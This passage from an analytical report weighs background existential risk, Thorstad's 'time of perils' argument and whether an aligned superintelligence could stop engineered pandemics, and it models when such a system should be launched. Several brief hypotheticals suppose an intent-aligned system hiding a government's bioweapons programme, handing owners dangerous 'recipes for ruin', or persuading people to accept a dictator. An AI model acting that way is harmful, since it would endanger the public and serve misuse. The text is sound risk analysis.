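The forecasters' figures cover extinction, while Ord's also include other existential catastrophes. That explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

The remaining transition risk in the earlier examples was 6% or 20%. Launching superintelligence at a 6% risk would be safer than a century without it on Ord's figures, but much more dangerous on the superforecasters'. However, it is misleading to compare an optimist's estimate of one risk with a pessimist's estimate of the other, because someone who thinks people are unlikely to cause extinction with a virus will probably also think them unlikely to cause it with an obedient superintelligence.

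The figures for a thousand years depend heavily on the assumption that risk stays constant. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats nuclear war as a state risk and the arrival of technologies such as synthetic biology as a separate transition. If humanity learns to live safely with synthetic biology, it won't have to repeat that transition. Most of Ord's 9% comes from new technologies, so the next century could be much more dangerous than later ones. But if new technologies keep arriving, it could be typical.

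### The time of perils

People who want to protect the long-term future often think existential risk is very high now. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad argues that this belief may undermine their case, because if the risk stays high, humanity will probably die out soon whatever anyone does now.

He starts with a simple model in which every century is worth the same amount, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

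v × (1 − r) ÷ r

If the risk is 20% per century, humanity can expect about four more centuries. If it is 0.1%, humanity can expect nearly a thousand.

Suppose somebody halves the risk in this century only. If r is 20%, this raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points. Survival secures five centuries on average, including this one, so the benefit is 10% of five centuries, or half a century. If r is 2%, halving it raises the chance of survival by only 1 point, but survival secures 50 centuries on average, so the benefit is again half a century. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one century in this model. For the same reason, Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticises people who estimate the value of preventing one catastrophe while ignoring the background risk that would remain.

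Survival now is worth much more if humanity is in a time of perils that will soon end. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the argument, calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, the cut is worth about 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century, because humanity would probably not survive until the safe period. If the later risk falls only to 1%, the cut is worth under two centuries even when the dangerous period is short. So the long-term argument for preventing a catastrophe now requires risk to fall both soon and by a large amount.

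### Whether the risk would fall by itself

Carl Sagan, the astronomer who popularised the idea, hoped that humanity would become wiser as well as more powerful, and Ord hopes that it will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. *High risk, low reward* objects that neither of them explains how wisdom would reduce risk by a factor of hundreds. If a country with 5% of the world's people cares only about its own citizens, merging it into a world government would make the safety of twenty times as many people count. That would help, but it wouldn't be nearly enough.

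Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes. But by Ord's estimates, these account for very little of the risk, so Thorstad doubts that moving into space would end the time of perils.

Economic growth offers a more detailed reason for hope. In a 2020 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner supposes that consumption makes the world more dangerous and that spending on safety makes it less so. As people get richer, another car or holiday matters less to them, while they have more to lose from a catastrophe. A sensible society would therefore shift workers from consumer goods to safety. In the model, risk is proportional to

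C^ε ÷ H^β

C is the output of consumer goods and H is the output of safety. ε measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, and β measures how strongly safety lowers it. If both are 1, doubling consumption while quadrupling safety halves the risk. Risk might rise for a few centuries and then fall towards zero.

If growth stopped near the peak of that curve, humanity would have dangerous weapons but not the wealth or technology to protect itself, which is why some people think technological stagnation is dangerous. If the risk stayed at Ord's 9% per century, a stagnant world would have only about a 39% chance of lasting a thousand years without a catastrophe. Rethink Priorities quotes someone who expects a future without AI to be "short and grim", most likely because people will kill themselves with synthetic biology, and otherwise because of stagnation, tyranny and a collapse in birth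 rates.

But stagnation would also stop people from inventing new weapons. If technology froze before anyone could engineer an extinction-level disease, most of the risk in Ord's table would never arise. The risks from nuclear war, environmental damage and natural causes add up to only about 0.3% per century, or 3% over a thousand years. So a complete halt is dangerous mainly if the worst weapons already exist or if knowledge spreads even when research stops. But a halt on superintelligence alone wouldn't freeze the rest of technology.

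Growth might not bring safety either. *High risk, low reward* points out that the dangers pessimists fear most come from technology, not consumption, and that technology improves weapons as well as defences. Even protective inventions can be dangerous, since a spacecraft that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Safety is a benefit that countries share, so each would like the others to pay for it. Aschenbrenner's result assumes that society spends its resources optimally, but governments rarely do.

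Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls have been white, meaning useful, and some have been grey, meaning both useful and harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, partly because they require materials that are very hard to produce. If anyone could have made an atomic bomb from ordinary household materials, some people would have done so, and no city would have been safe. Physicists had no control over how hard bombs would be to make, and they found out only after they had started the research.

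People can't uninvent a dangerous technology. According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, a civilisation that keeps inventing things will at some point become extremely likely to be devastated, unless it gets much better at stopping dangerous individuals and settling disputes between states. Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Stopping dangerous individuals might require watching everyone all the time. That would protect people from a devastating technology, but it would also give a government the means to rule them permanently, and such permanent rule could itself be an existential catastrophe.

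The vulnerable world hypothesis weakens the argument that humanity is safe because it has survived every invention so far. Future inventions may not require the large teams or rare materials that past ones did. But the hypothesis doesn't give a yearly risk, and nobody knows whether any possible invention would destroy civilization by default.

### Whether an aligned superintelligence would make it fall

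Thorstad criticises the hopes that wisdom, growth or space travel will end the time of perils. He sets aside the argument that AI could end it, because answering that argument would take too long, so he leaves open the possibility that matters most for this report.

Rethink Priorities lists 18 assumptions behind the claim that preventing existential risk is overwhelmingly important because aligned AI would make humanity safe. Five concern whether the risk would fall and stay low. They are that aligned AI could deal with the other dangers, could stop anyone from deploying a misaligned rival, would stay aligned indefinitely, would never come under the control of people who would misuse it, and would not fail to anticipate any danger. It is unclear how far it could stop an engineered pandemic or an unforeseen catastrophe. Rethink Priorities warns that stopping every would-be attacker might require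 more surveillance than people would tolerate, and that AI could speed up arms races.

If all 18 assumptions were necessary and independent, and each had a 50% chance of being true, there would be a 0.0004% chance that all of them were true. The report cautions against taking this kind of calculation too seriously. Many of the 18 are also irrelevant once alignment is solved, such as the assumption that alignment is hard. If the five about lowering risk were independent and each had a 75% chance of being true, there would be about a 24% chance that all five were true. The true figure could be higher, because an AI that can handle one danger is more likely to be able to handle the others.

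Even a small chance would count for a lot on the impersonal view. Take Ord's 9% per century as permanent. By Thorstad's formula, humanity can then expect about 10 more centuries. Suppose an aligned superintelligence has a chance q of lowering the risk to 0.1% per century, which would give humanity 999 centuries, and otherwise leaves the risk unchanged. If the launch carries a 20% remaining transition risk, building is better when

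0.8 × [999q + 10(1 − q)] > 10

q > about 0.3%

If the superforecasters' figure of 0.8% per century is right, humanity can expect 124 more centuries without superintelligence, and q has to exceed about 3.5%. That is more than ten times the chance required under the higher risk estimate, but it is still small. Someone who thinks there is a 24% chance that superintelligence would make humanity safe should favour building it on either estimate, as long as they value future centuries equally and accept a gamble that usually doesn't pay off.

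The calculation assumes that the world can never become safe without superintelligence. If better institutions and narrower AI could also bring the risk down to 0.1% per century, launching superintelligence would mean taking a 20% risk for almost no extra safety. The long-term case therefore depends less on whether the background risk is 1% or 9% this century than on whether people could lower it without superintelligence.

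## Whether an aligned system would stop an engineered pandemic or an unforeseen catastrophe

Engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers make up most of Ord's estimate of background risk, so an aligned superintelligence would have to guard against both to make the world much safer. Pandemics are easier to think about because public-health workers already know what stopping one involves. They try to keep a dangerous disease from escaping, detect it early if it does, develop, test and distribute a vaccine, and limit infections in the meantime. More intelligence would greatly speed up some of these steps but barely affect others.

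### The time available

Suppose that 100 people have a new disease and that infections double every 3 days. If nothing slows the spread, the number of infections reaches 8 billion after

3 × log₂(8,000,000,000 ÷ 100) ≈ 79 days

This is close to a worst case. Real epidemics slow down as they run out of people to infect, and many diseases spread more slowly from the start. Since May 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo has been fighting an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare type of Ebola. ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) gives 5,514 confirmed cases by 22 August, and WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives 11,613 by 17 November. At that rate, the total takes about twelve weeks to double.

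Slowing a fast disease gives people much more time to respond. If infected people pass it on about 5 days after catching it, a doubling time of 3 days means each person infects about 3.2 others. Halving that number to 1.6 lengthens the doubling time to 7.5 days. After 100 days, about a million people would have caught the disease, instead of everyone. Preventing a little over two-thirds of infections would make the outbreak shrink.

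### Preventing release

The surest way to stop an engineered disease is to keep anyone from making it. Proposals from Harvard's Belfer Center would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders and verify their customers, and sensitive laboratories to hold a licence. A central AI system would also predict what an ordered sequence might do in human cells before a company made it. A superintelligence should be very good at this prediction, since it could recognise a danger unlike any known one.

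An aligned system that screened DNA orders could check only the orders sent to it. A company in a country that didn't require screening could go on selling to anyone, so governments would have to agree on the rules, and that takes much longer than checking a sequence.

Governments might also exempt their own laboratories. The Soviet Union ran its enormous biological weapons programme in secret after signing a treaty that banned such weapons. An intent-aligned superintelligence working for such a government would help hide its programme.

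### Detecting an outbreak

The World Health Organization first heard of an unknown and deadly illness in the Congo on 5 May 2026, according to Gavi's *Bundibugyo, the rare virus causing a deadly new Ebola outbreak* (2026). Confirming the cause took ten more days, partly because standard field tests often miss this virus and partly because the outbreak began in a conflict zone where good tests were hard to get. If infections double every 3 days, a ten-day delay multiplies them by about ten.

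A superintelligence could probably have suggested the right virus within minutes of seeing the patients' symptoms and failed tests. It could also watch hospital records for unusual clusters of illness, or search genetic data from sewage for anything growing quickly. Sewage monitoring could catch a disease before many people felt ill.

All this depends on health workers collecting samples, and better software won't help them if they can't get past a roadblock. CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) describes laboratories that had suitable tests and blood from survivors but lost time because they couldn't move samples or settle agreements between countries. CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, regards these as problems of governance as much as logistics.

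### Designing and testing a vaccine

Vaccine design is already quick. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in 36 hours, according to CEPI, so a superintelligence that designed it instantly would have saved only a day and a half. But Britain did not authorise the first fully tested vaccine, Pfizer's, until 326 days after the virus's genome was published in January 2020.

Most of the remaining time is spent preparing trials, running them and making doses. IPPS's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75* records that University of Oxford researchers gave their Bundibugyo vaccine to the first volunteer on 24 July 2026. The first participant in a trial of whether it works received a dose on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026). By then the outbreak had killed 6,082 people.

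| Days after WHO first heard of the outbreak | Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine | Oxford's Bundibugyo vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| First dose in a safety trial | 76 | 80 |
| First dose in a large trial of whether it works | 209 | 209 |
| First emergency authorisation | 353 | None by day 209 |

After Covid-19, governments and health organisations adopted the "100 Days Mission", which aims to have safe and effective vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. On day 100 of the Bundibugyo emergency, two vaccines were in safety trials and neither was yet being tested for whether it worked. Even a vaccine ready by day 100 would arrive three weeks too late for a disease that could infect everyone in 79 days.

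Intelligence could help more before an outbreak than during one. CEPI credits earlier work on related viruses for much of the progress on Bundibugyo. A superintelligence could extend this approach to every family of viruses that infects people, designing vaccines in advance and predicting which would be safe. Some testing could then happen before anyone fell ill.

A fast pandemic would shorten one part of a vaccine trial, the wait for enough participants to catch the disease. Suppose 15,000 people get the vaccine, 15,000 get a placebo, and the researchers need 150 infections to reach a conclusion. If 0.1% of unvaccinated people catch the disease each week, a trial of a perfect vaccine takes ten weeks. If 1% do, it takes one week, plus the time immunity takes to develop.

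Governments could also skip the testing. Suppose a disease kills half the people it infects, and a superintelligence with an excellent record predicts that a vaccine has a 95% chance of working and a 1% chance of seriously harming each recipient. Most people who expected to catch the disease should take the vaccine without waiting. So part of the delay in testing is a choice, and people could reasonably choose differently in a worse emergency. But they would have to trust the superintelligence's prediction and be legally allowed to act on it.

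### Making and distributing it

The Serum Institute of India made Bundibugyo vaccine for trials within two weeks of receiving the materials, but making enough for everyone is harder. Suppose factories can produce 10 million doses in the first month and double their output every month. They would need almost ten months to make 8 billion doses. To finish in 100 days at the same rate of growth, they would have to start with nearly 900 million doses a month, and that capacity would have to exist before the outbreak.

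A superintelligence could design vaccines that are easier to make, and robots could build the factories. If it had been running for ten years before the pandemic, the world might have plenty of spare manufacturing capacity, but after only a month the world would have roughly the factories it has now.

Somebody also has to pay for factories that stand idle most of the time. Pasteur Network's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026) describes falling investment in pandemic vaccines and treatments so soon after Covid-19, and heavy reliance on a few funders. African health authorities and WHO asked for $518 million to respond to Bundibugyo, but only $333 million had been paid out by late August. Perhaps the best reason to expect a superintelligence to help here is that it might make factories very cheap, so building them would depend less on governments' generosity.

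Delivering vaccines takes time too. COVAX, an international programme for sharing Covid-19 vaccines, delivered almost two billion doses to 146 countries, according to CEPI's *Our impact*. Giving everyone on Earth two doses would have required eight times as many.

### Protecting people in the meantime

ESCMID reports that Uganda had 20 confirmed cases of Bundibugyo and two deaths, and announced on 28 July that it had stopped local transmission. It did this without an approved vaccine, while the outbreak across the border in the Congo kept growing. WHO calls rising insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response there. Of the 720 deaths reported in the Congo in the three weeks to 17 November, 452 happened outside treatment centres, often because patients were found late or couldn't reach care.

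Ebola spreads mainly through contact with body fluids, so isolating patients works unusually well. An airborne disease would be much harder to contain. But good masks and filtered air work against airborne diseases that nobody has identified yet, and they don't need a new trial for each virus. A superintelligence could design masks that people are willing to wear all day, though somebody would still have to make them before the outbreak. It could also plan food deliveries to people who stay at home.

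Preventing extinction is much easier than preventing a terrible pandemic, since a few thousand survivors might be enough to rebuild the population. An aligned superintelligence could probably supply a few hundred thousand people with clean air and food until the danger had passed. But governments could build shelters and stockpile masks without one, so humanity needs superintelligence less for preventing extinction than for any other part of the defence.

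### Whether AI would make the danger worse first

Dickens (2026), in *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better*, argues that AI will increase the danger long before it can remove it. He says that even a brilliant biologist who wanted to kill everyone would not currently know how. AI that speeds up biology will make that knowledge available sooner, even if every model refuses to discuss weapons, because people can use general scientific knowledge for their own purposes. If AI fits a century of progress into a decade, the danger arrives in ten years instead of a hundred, and governments have much less time to prepare.

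Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates misuse at Google DeepMind, told The Irish Times (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026) that people use the same information to create a bioweapon as to create a vaccine.

It is less clear how much AI already helps people who want to cause harm. AI models do very well on written tests. On one test of troubleshooting virology experiments, expert virologists averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and recent models alone scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also found that AI substantially improved novices' results on computer-based tasks.

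In a trial of laboratory work, however, novices with AI did not complete the core tasks more often than novices without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps in producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the filters that block dangerous biological requests switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

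So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

The models frequently gave participants wrong advice, according to an analysis by SecureBio and RAND listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. The trial is therefore less reassuring about newer models, which may make fewer mistakes. In September 2026 Anthropic described its models as "approaching or exceeding expert performance" on difficult scientific tasks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. Another developer, Reflection, ran a small trial in which novices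 made plans but did no laboratory work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the results were not statistically significant, and Reflection's laboratory trials are at an early stage.

In a 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

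But o3 was also one of the models in the laboratory trial, where AI helped novices only a little. The experts may therefore have been right that the risk depends on AI's practical help, but wrong to treat a test score as a sign of that help. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is also far from an existential catastrophe.

The experts' estimates imply that safeguards could remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI would add. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median estimate of the risk was 1.25% a year. It fell to 0.4% if companies kept their models proprietary and hard to trick, and if the law required DNA sellers to screen their customers and orders. The safeguards would have to hold at every company with a capable model, and Dickens doubts that they would.

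His argument about speed is plausible, but it requires comparing the total risk over the whole dangerous period with AI and without it. A yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to about 9.5% over a century, and a yearly risk of 1% adds up to about 9.6% over a decade. So making progress ten times faster changes the total very little if the yearly risk also rises tenfold. If factories, laws and stockpiles can't keep up and the yearly risk rises to 2%, the total over the decade is about 18%. Dickens allows that AI scientists might do less dangerous work than human ones, which would lower the total.

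He also thinks it doesn't matter here whether attack or defence is easier, because the chance of an extinction-level disease rises from zero to above zero either way. That is true, but the size of the increase matters a great deal. Nielsen (2024) points out in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that the order in which technologies arrive can decide whether one of them is catastrophic. A disease that would devastate an unprepared world might do little harm if people were already immune.

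One reader of Dickens's post compares biology with cybersecurity, where defenders who get a powerful AI slightly before attackers do can repair the weaknesses it finds. The comparison is too hopeful, because vaccinating a billion people takes much longer than sending a software update to a billion computers, which a company can do overnight. Another reader suggests directing AI towards defence instead of speeding everything up. Britain has started to do this with an AI Biosecurity Lab, which has £100 million of public money and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

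Dickens is probably right that AI short of superintelligence will make biological risk worse for a while. But a world that stops at narrower AI and keeps improving it may face much of the same danger without a superintelligence to help. His argument is a stronger case against building superintelligence if doing so requires a rush that speeds up all AI progress.

### Dangers nobody has foreseen

Nielsen asks whether people will ever discover "recipes for ruin", simple instructions, cheap to carry out, that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today. But Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, assured colleagues during the Second World War that the atomic bomb would never go off. It was hard to believe, without knowing a good deal of recent physics, that bringing two pieces of metal together could destroy a city.

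A superintelligence could work through the consequences of what people already know in physics, chemistry and biology, and warn them about dangerous lines of research. It might identify a danger years before anyone built a laboratory to run the experiment.

An aligned system couldn't foresee everything this way, because some facts can be learned only by observation, however clever the observer is. If the first experiment is itself the catastrophe, the observation comes too late to prevent it. A thorough search for recipes for ruin would also produce a collection of them, which an intent-aligned system would give to its owner on request.

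General defences help against surprises because they don't depend on knowing what is coming. Sewage monitoring can detect a virus that nobody has seen before, and a store of food is useful after a volcanic eruption as well as in a pandemic. These defences give a superintelligence time to work on the particular danger, but they are useless against anything that destroys the world within hours.

Foresight also has to lead to action. Suppose people spot half of all new dangers in advance, and stop 90% of those but only 30% of the rest. Then 40% of new dangers end in disaster. If a superintelligence helps people spot 95% of new dangers, the share that end in disaster falls to 13%, but almost three-quarters of those disasters now come from dangers that people saw and failed to stop.

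### Mirror life

Human scientists have already foreseen at least one strange danger, the "mirror" bacterium. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium's molecules would have the opposite handedness. Immune systems recognise molecules largely by their shape, so they might fail to detect it.

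In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create a mirror organism, and published a 299-page technical report on the dangers. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had regarded creating one as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds. They thought creating one was at least a decade away.

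The danger is uncertain because nobody has observed a mirror organism. Such an organism would find fewer nutrients it could use. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news article, cites British scientific advisers who noted that reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade immunity but also make it less able to infect normal cells. A superintelligence might settle such questions by simulation, which would be very valuable because nobody should do the direct experiment.

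Mirror life is an example of how people can sometimes recognise a new danger years in advance by reasoning from known biology. It is little evidence of how many dangers they miss, because unnoticed dangers can't be counted. Researchers had also been making mirror molecules for decades before the warning about mirror life, so a superintelligence might well have raised the alarm earlier.

The remaining problem is mostly political. The scientists want to continue work on useful mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs, while stopping work aimed at a living mirror cell. Every country with capable laboratories would have to observe that distinction. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes a biologist who says that almost everyone agrees about the danger, but finds that preventing it is harder than one might expect. Meanwhile, progress in AI is bringing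 the technology closer.

### Whether protection would require mass surveillance

Dickens doubts that people could stay in control and still be safe. He argues that if people are free to use advanced biology, some can make weapons with it. To prevent this, either AI would have to control all of science, or a government would have to use AI to control everyone else.

This is too stark if making a dangerous disease requires something few people have, because inspectors can then watch DNA sellers and specialised laboratories and leave everyone else alone. Constant surveillance of the whole population is necessary only if almost anyone could make the weapon from ordinary materials, as in the bleakest version of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis.

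Watching fewer people also produces fewer false alarms. Suppose a system flags 0.1% of the innocent people it watches. If it watches all 8 billion people, it flags about 8 million innocent ones. If it watches a million people who work with sensitive biology, it flags about a thousand, and human investigators could look into each case.

A superintelligence would make fewer mistakes, but intent can be hard to judge even from detailed records. Scripps News reports that over 30 days, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts on its systems that might have been dangerous, and it couldn't tell whether the people involved meant harm or were doing legitimate science. The users in Anthropic's published examples were working scientists. To be more certain, a superintelligence might need to read users' private messages as well.

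Some monitoring reveals very little about individuals. Sewage testing, for example, can show that a virus is spreading in a city without showing who has it. A reader of Dickens's post suggests using AI systems that can monitor only biological threats, with outsiders able to verify that limit and checks on the people who run the systems. Better defences also reduce the need for surveillance, because a society that can contain an outbreak doesn't have to catch every attacker beforehand.

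The danger is greatest with an intent-aligned superintelligence that can read everyone's messages. Its owner could redirect it from finding terrorists to finding political opponents with a single instruction. If such a system lowered the chance of extinction from a pandemic by 2 percentage points but raised the chance of a permanent tyranny by 3, it would increase existential risk on balance.

### Whether people would take the advice

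During a pandemic, a superintelligence would need cooperation from people who might distrust it. In the earlier example, each infected person infects 3.2 others. Suppose the superintelligence recommends measures that cut this number by 80% for anyone who follows them. If everyone does, each person infects about 0.6 others and the outbreak dies out. If only three-quarters do, the average is about 1.3 and the outbreak keeps growing.

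Cooperation on that scale is far from certain. One reader of Dickens's post thinks the United States is worse prepared for a pandemic than it was before Covid-19, because much of the public came to see the danger as overblown and lost trust in health officials. Libnanews' *Ebola* (2026) reports that WHO has verified at least 94 attacks on health care in the Congo since it declared the Bundibugyo emergency. Some people who refuse help in such places have good reasons to distrust those offering it, and they might trust a machine owned by a foreign company even less.

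Unlike any health ministry, a superintelligence could talk to every person in their own language for as long as they liked and answer the particular worry that was stopping them from getting vaccinated, which would probably persuade many people. But a system that can persuade nearly everyone to take a vaccine can also persuade them to accept a dictator, so people would have some reason to be wary of it.

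Leaders may be a bigger obstacle than the public. An intent-aligned system advises the people who control it, and a president who doesn't want to close the airports before an election can keep its warning secret. A value-aligned system might warn everyone, but it couldn't close the airports unless people had given it that power.

The most dependable protections may therefore be ones that require people to do very little in an emergency. Filtered air in a school protects even children whose parents think the disease is a hoax. But a government has to install the filters before anyone is ill, when a warning is easiest to ignore.

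## Building now, later or never

Air filters, vaccine factories and treaties take years to put in place, which is a reason to delay launching even an aligned superintelligence. A better-prepared world is less likely to suffer a war or a coup when the system arrives. But a longer wait leaves more time for other catastrophes, and people keep dying of ordinary causes. The best time to launch depends on how quickly waiting makes the launch safer and how much harm the delay causes.

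### The best moment to launch

Suppose that all that matters is whether humanity gets safely through the launch. For that to happen, it has to survive until the launch, and then the launch has to succeed. Bostrom cites a minimal model of this kind among earlier work on timing. If background risk is r a year and the transition risk after t years is k(t), the chance of a good outcome is

e^(−rt) × (1 − k(t))

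Waiting lowers the chance of surviving until launch but, if the world uses the time well, raises the chance that the launch succeeds. The best time to launch is when the chance of success is growing, in relative terms, as fast as background risk accumulates.

Suppose the transition risk falls at a steady rate s, so that k(t) = k₀ × e^(−st). The chance of success, 1 − k, then grows by s × k a year, which in relative terms is s × k ÷ (1 − k). Setting this equal to r and solving for k gives the highest risk at which it makes sense to launch:

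k = r ÷ (r + s)

If r is 0.1% and s is 10%, this is about 1%. At a transition risk of 6%, waiting another year raises the chance of success from 94% to 94.6%. That relative gain of about 0.6% is larger than the 0.1% background risk, so waiting is better. At a transition risk of 1%, another year adds 0.1 percentage points, which is no more than the background risk from waiting.

| Background risk per year | Transition risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year |
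|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008% (median superforecaster) | 0.8% | 0.08% | 0.02% |
| 0.1% (close to Ord's figure) | 9% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 2% |

The acceptable risk is highest when the world is dangerous and waiting achieves little. It can also differ between humanity and whoever controls the launch. A government that fears nuclear war might put its own yearly risk of destruction at 1%, even if the risk of human extinction is 0.1%. It would then be willing to launch at a transition risk of 9%, although humanity as a whole should wait until that risk falls to 1%.

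Waiting is also worthwhile only up to a limit. If the transition risk starts at 6% and background risk is 0.1% a year, waiting more than about 62 years does more harm than good, even if it makes the launch perfectly safe.

Never building superintelligence does badly in this model because a constant background risk eventually destroys everyone. It does better if the world can become safe without superintelligence. But even if that safe world had 90% of the value of one with an aligned superintelligence, as in the earlier example of AI tools, building would be better once the transition risk fell below 10%. So, leaving aside objections about consent, someone who wants to rule out superintelligence forever has to show that the risk will stay too high, not just that it is too high now.

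### Waiting after alignment is solved

Solving alignment lowers k but does not change the acceptable level of risk. Suppose the remaining transition risk is 6% and falls by 10% a year, with background risk at 0.1% a year. The best time to launch is about 18 years away, and waiting until then raises the chance of a good outcome from 94% to about 97%. If the remaining risk is 20%, the best wait is about 30 years, and the chance rises from 80% to 96%.

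Alignment research would no longer do much to reduce that risk. Reducing it would require governments to agree on how to divide the gains, auditors to learn to find secret loyalties, and rival projects to find ways to check on each other. There is no particular reason to expect diplomats to cut the risk by 10% a year. If they cut it by only 1% a year, the acceptable risk would be 9%, so it would be best to launch at once with a remaining risk of 6%.

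The remaining risk could also rise during a delay. According to Herd, the danger of a surprise attack grows with the number of people who own obedient AI, and that number will probably grow as computers get cheaper. In that case, waiting adds background risk and makes the launch more dangerous. A world that has solved alignment should therefore wait only if it uses the time to make war and seizure of power less likely.

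### Fifty years or a million

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* applies similar reasoning to a world that has not solved alignment. It estimates a 50% chance that a superintelligence built in 2022 would cause an existential catastrophe, and assumes that each year of alignment research lowers this by one percentage point. Using Ord's estimates, it puts the risks that accumulate with time, such as nuclear war, at 0.003% a year. A year's delay would therefore prevent about 300 times as much risk as it added.

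New technologies such as synthetic biology make waiting riskier. The paper estimates their combined risk at about 8% this century, or about 0.08% a year if spread evenly. Even so, a year's delay would prevent about twelve times as much risk as it added. If progress really continued at one percentage point a year, waiting fifty years would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to about 96%.

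The paper does not recommend waiting for hundreds of years, because alignment research would probably have diminishing returns while dangerous technologies kept arriving. Its starting risk and rate of progress are rough guesses, but they could be wrong by a factor of several without changing its conclusion that some delay would have been worthwhile. There is less room for error once alignment is solved. If the remaining risk is 6%, waiting can remove at most 6 percentage points, and a background risk of 0.08% a year would cancel that entire benefit in about 77 years.

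In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued from an impersonal view that even very long delays in technological development can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. The "waste" is all the good lives that go unlived while the resources of space are unused.

On this view, delay loses little of the future's value. Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years and each year is equally valuable. A delay of ten million years would lose 1% of the total, so it would be worth accepting if it cut the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. A fifty-year delay would lose one part in 20 million.

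But the world has to survive the delay. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe over fifty years is about 5%, and that risk is a million times as bad as the lost time. On the impersonal view, then, background risk accounts for nearly all of the harm from waiting, and a safe enough world could wait a very long time without losing much.

### Waiting when people are dying

For people alive today, the main danger of waiting is that they will die before the launch. Bostrom's timing models therefore use the 2.5% yearly risk of death from his simpler choice between launching now and never, in place of a small risk of extinction. In his basic model, the transition risk falls by a constant percentage each year, and a successful launch cuts the yearly risk of death to 1 in 1,400. Life expectancy is highest if people launch when the transition risk has fallen to

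(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + s)

As before, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after the launch. If s is 10%, the acceptable risk is about 19%. With the same rate of progress and a background risk of 0.1%, someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait until the risk fell to 1%.

Here are some of the waits that maximise life expectancy in Bostrom's basic model:

| Yearly fall in transition risk | Risk is 5% at first | 20% at first | 50% at first |
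|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

For a 50% risk, waits as long as a decade make sense only when safety improves moderately slowly. If progress is very slow, a patient who waits loses years of life for almost no extra safety. If it is very fast, the launch is soon safe enough that a long wait is unnecessary.

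Other assumptions change these dates by years, but seldom by decades. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the 3% yearly discount for impatience used earlier raises the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years, because the distant centuries that a launch might add are then worth less. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best delay falls to 6.7 years, since impatient people want the better life sooner. Adding a moderate aversion to gambling with one's life raises it to 8.4 years.

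Making life after the launch even better has less and less effect on when a person would want to launch. Once nearly everything she hopes for comes after the launch, she mainly wants to maximise her chance of reaching it alive, and that chance depends on the risks rather than on how good the future is.

The results change much more if the medicine extends life by less. If a successful launch would give people 60 more years instead of 1,400, the acceptable risk falls from 19% to about 6.5%, and with an initial risk of 20%, the best wait rises from 8 months to about 11 years. The best wait would also be longer for someone who thinks a life is complete at about seventy and further years add little. Bostrom rejects that view because he thinks people who hold it are mostly reacting to the frailty and loneliness of old age, which the new medicine is supposed to remove.

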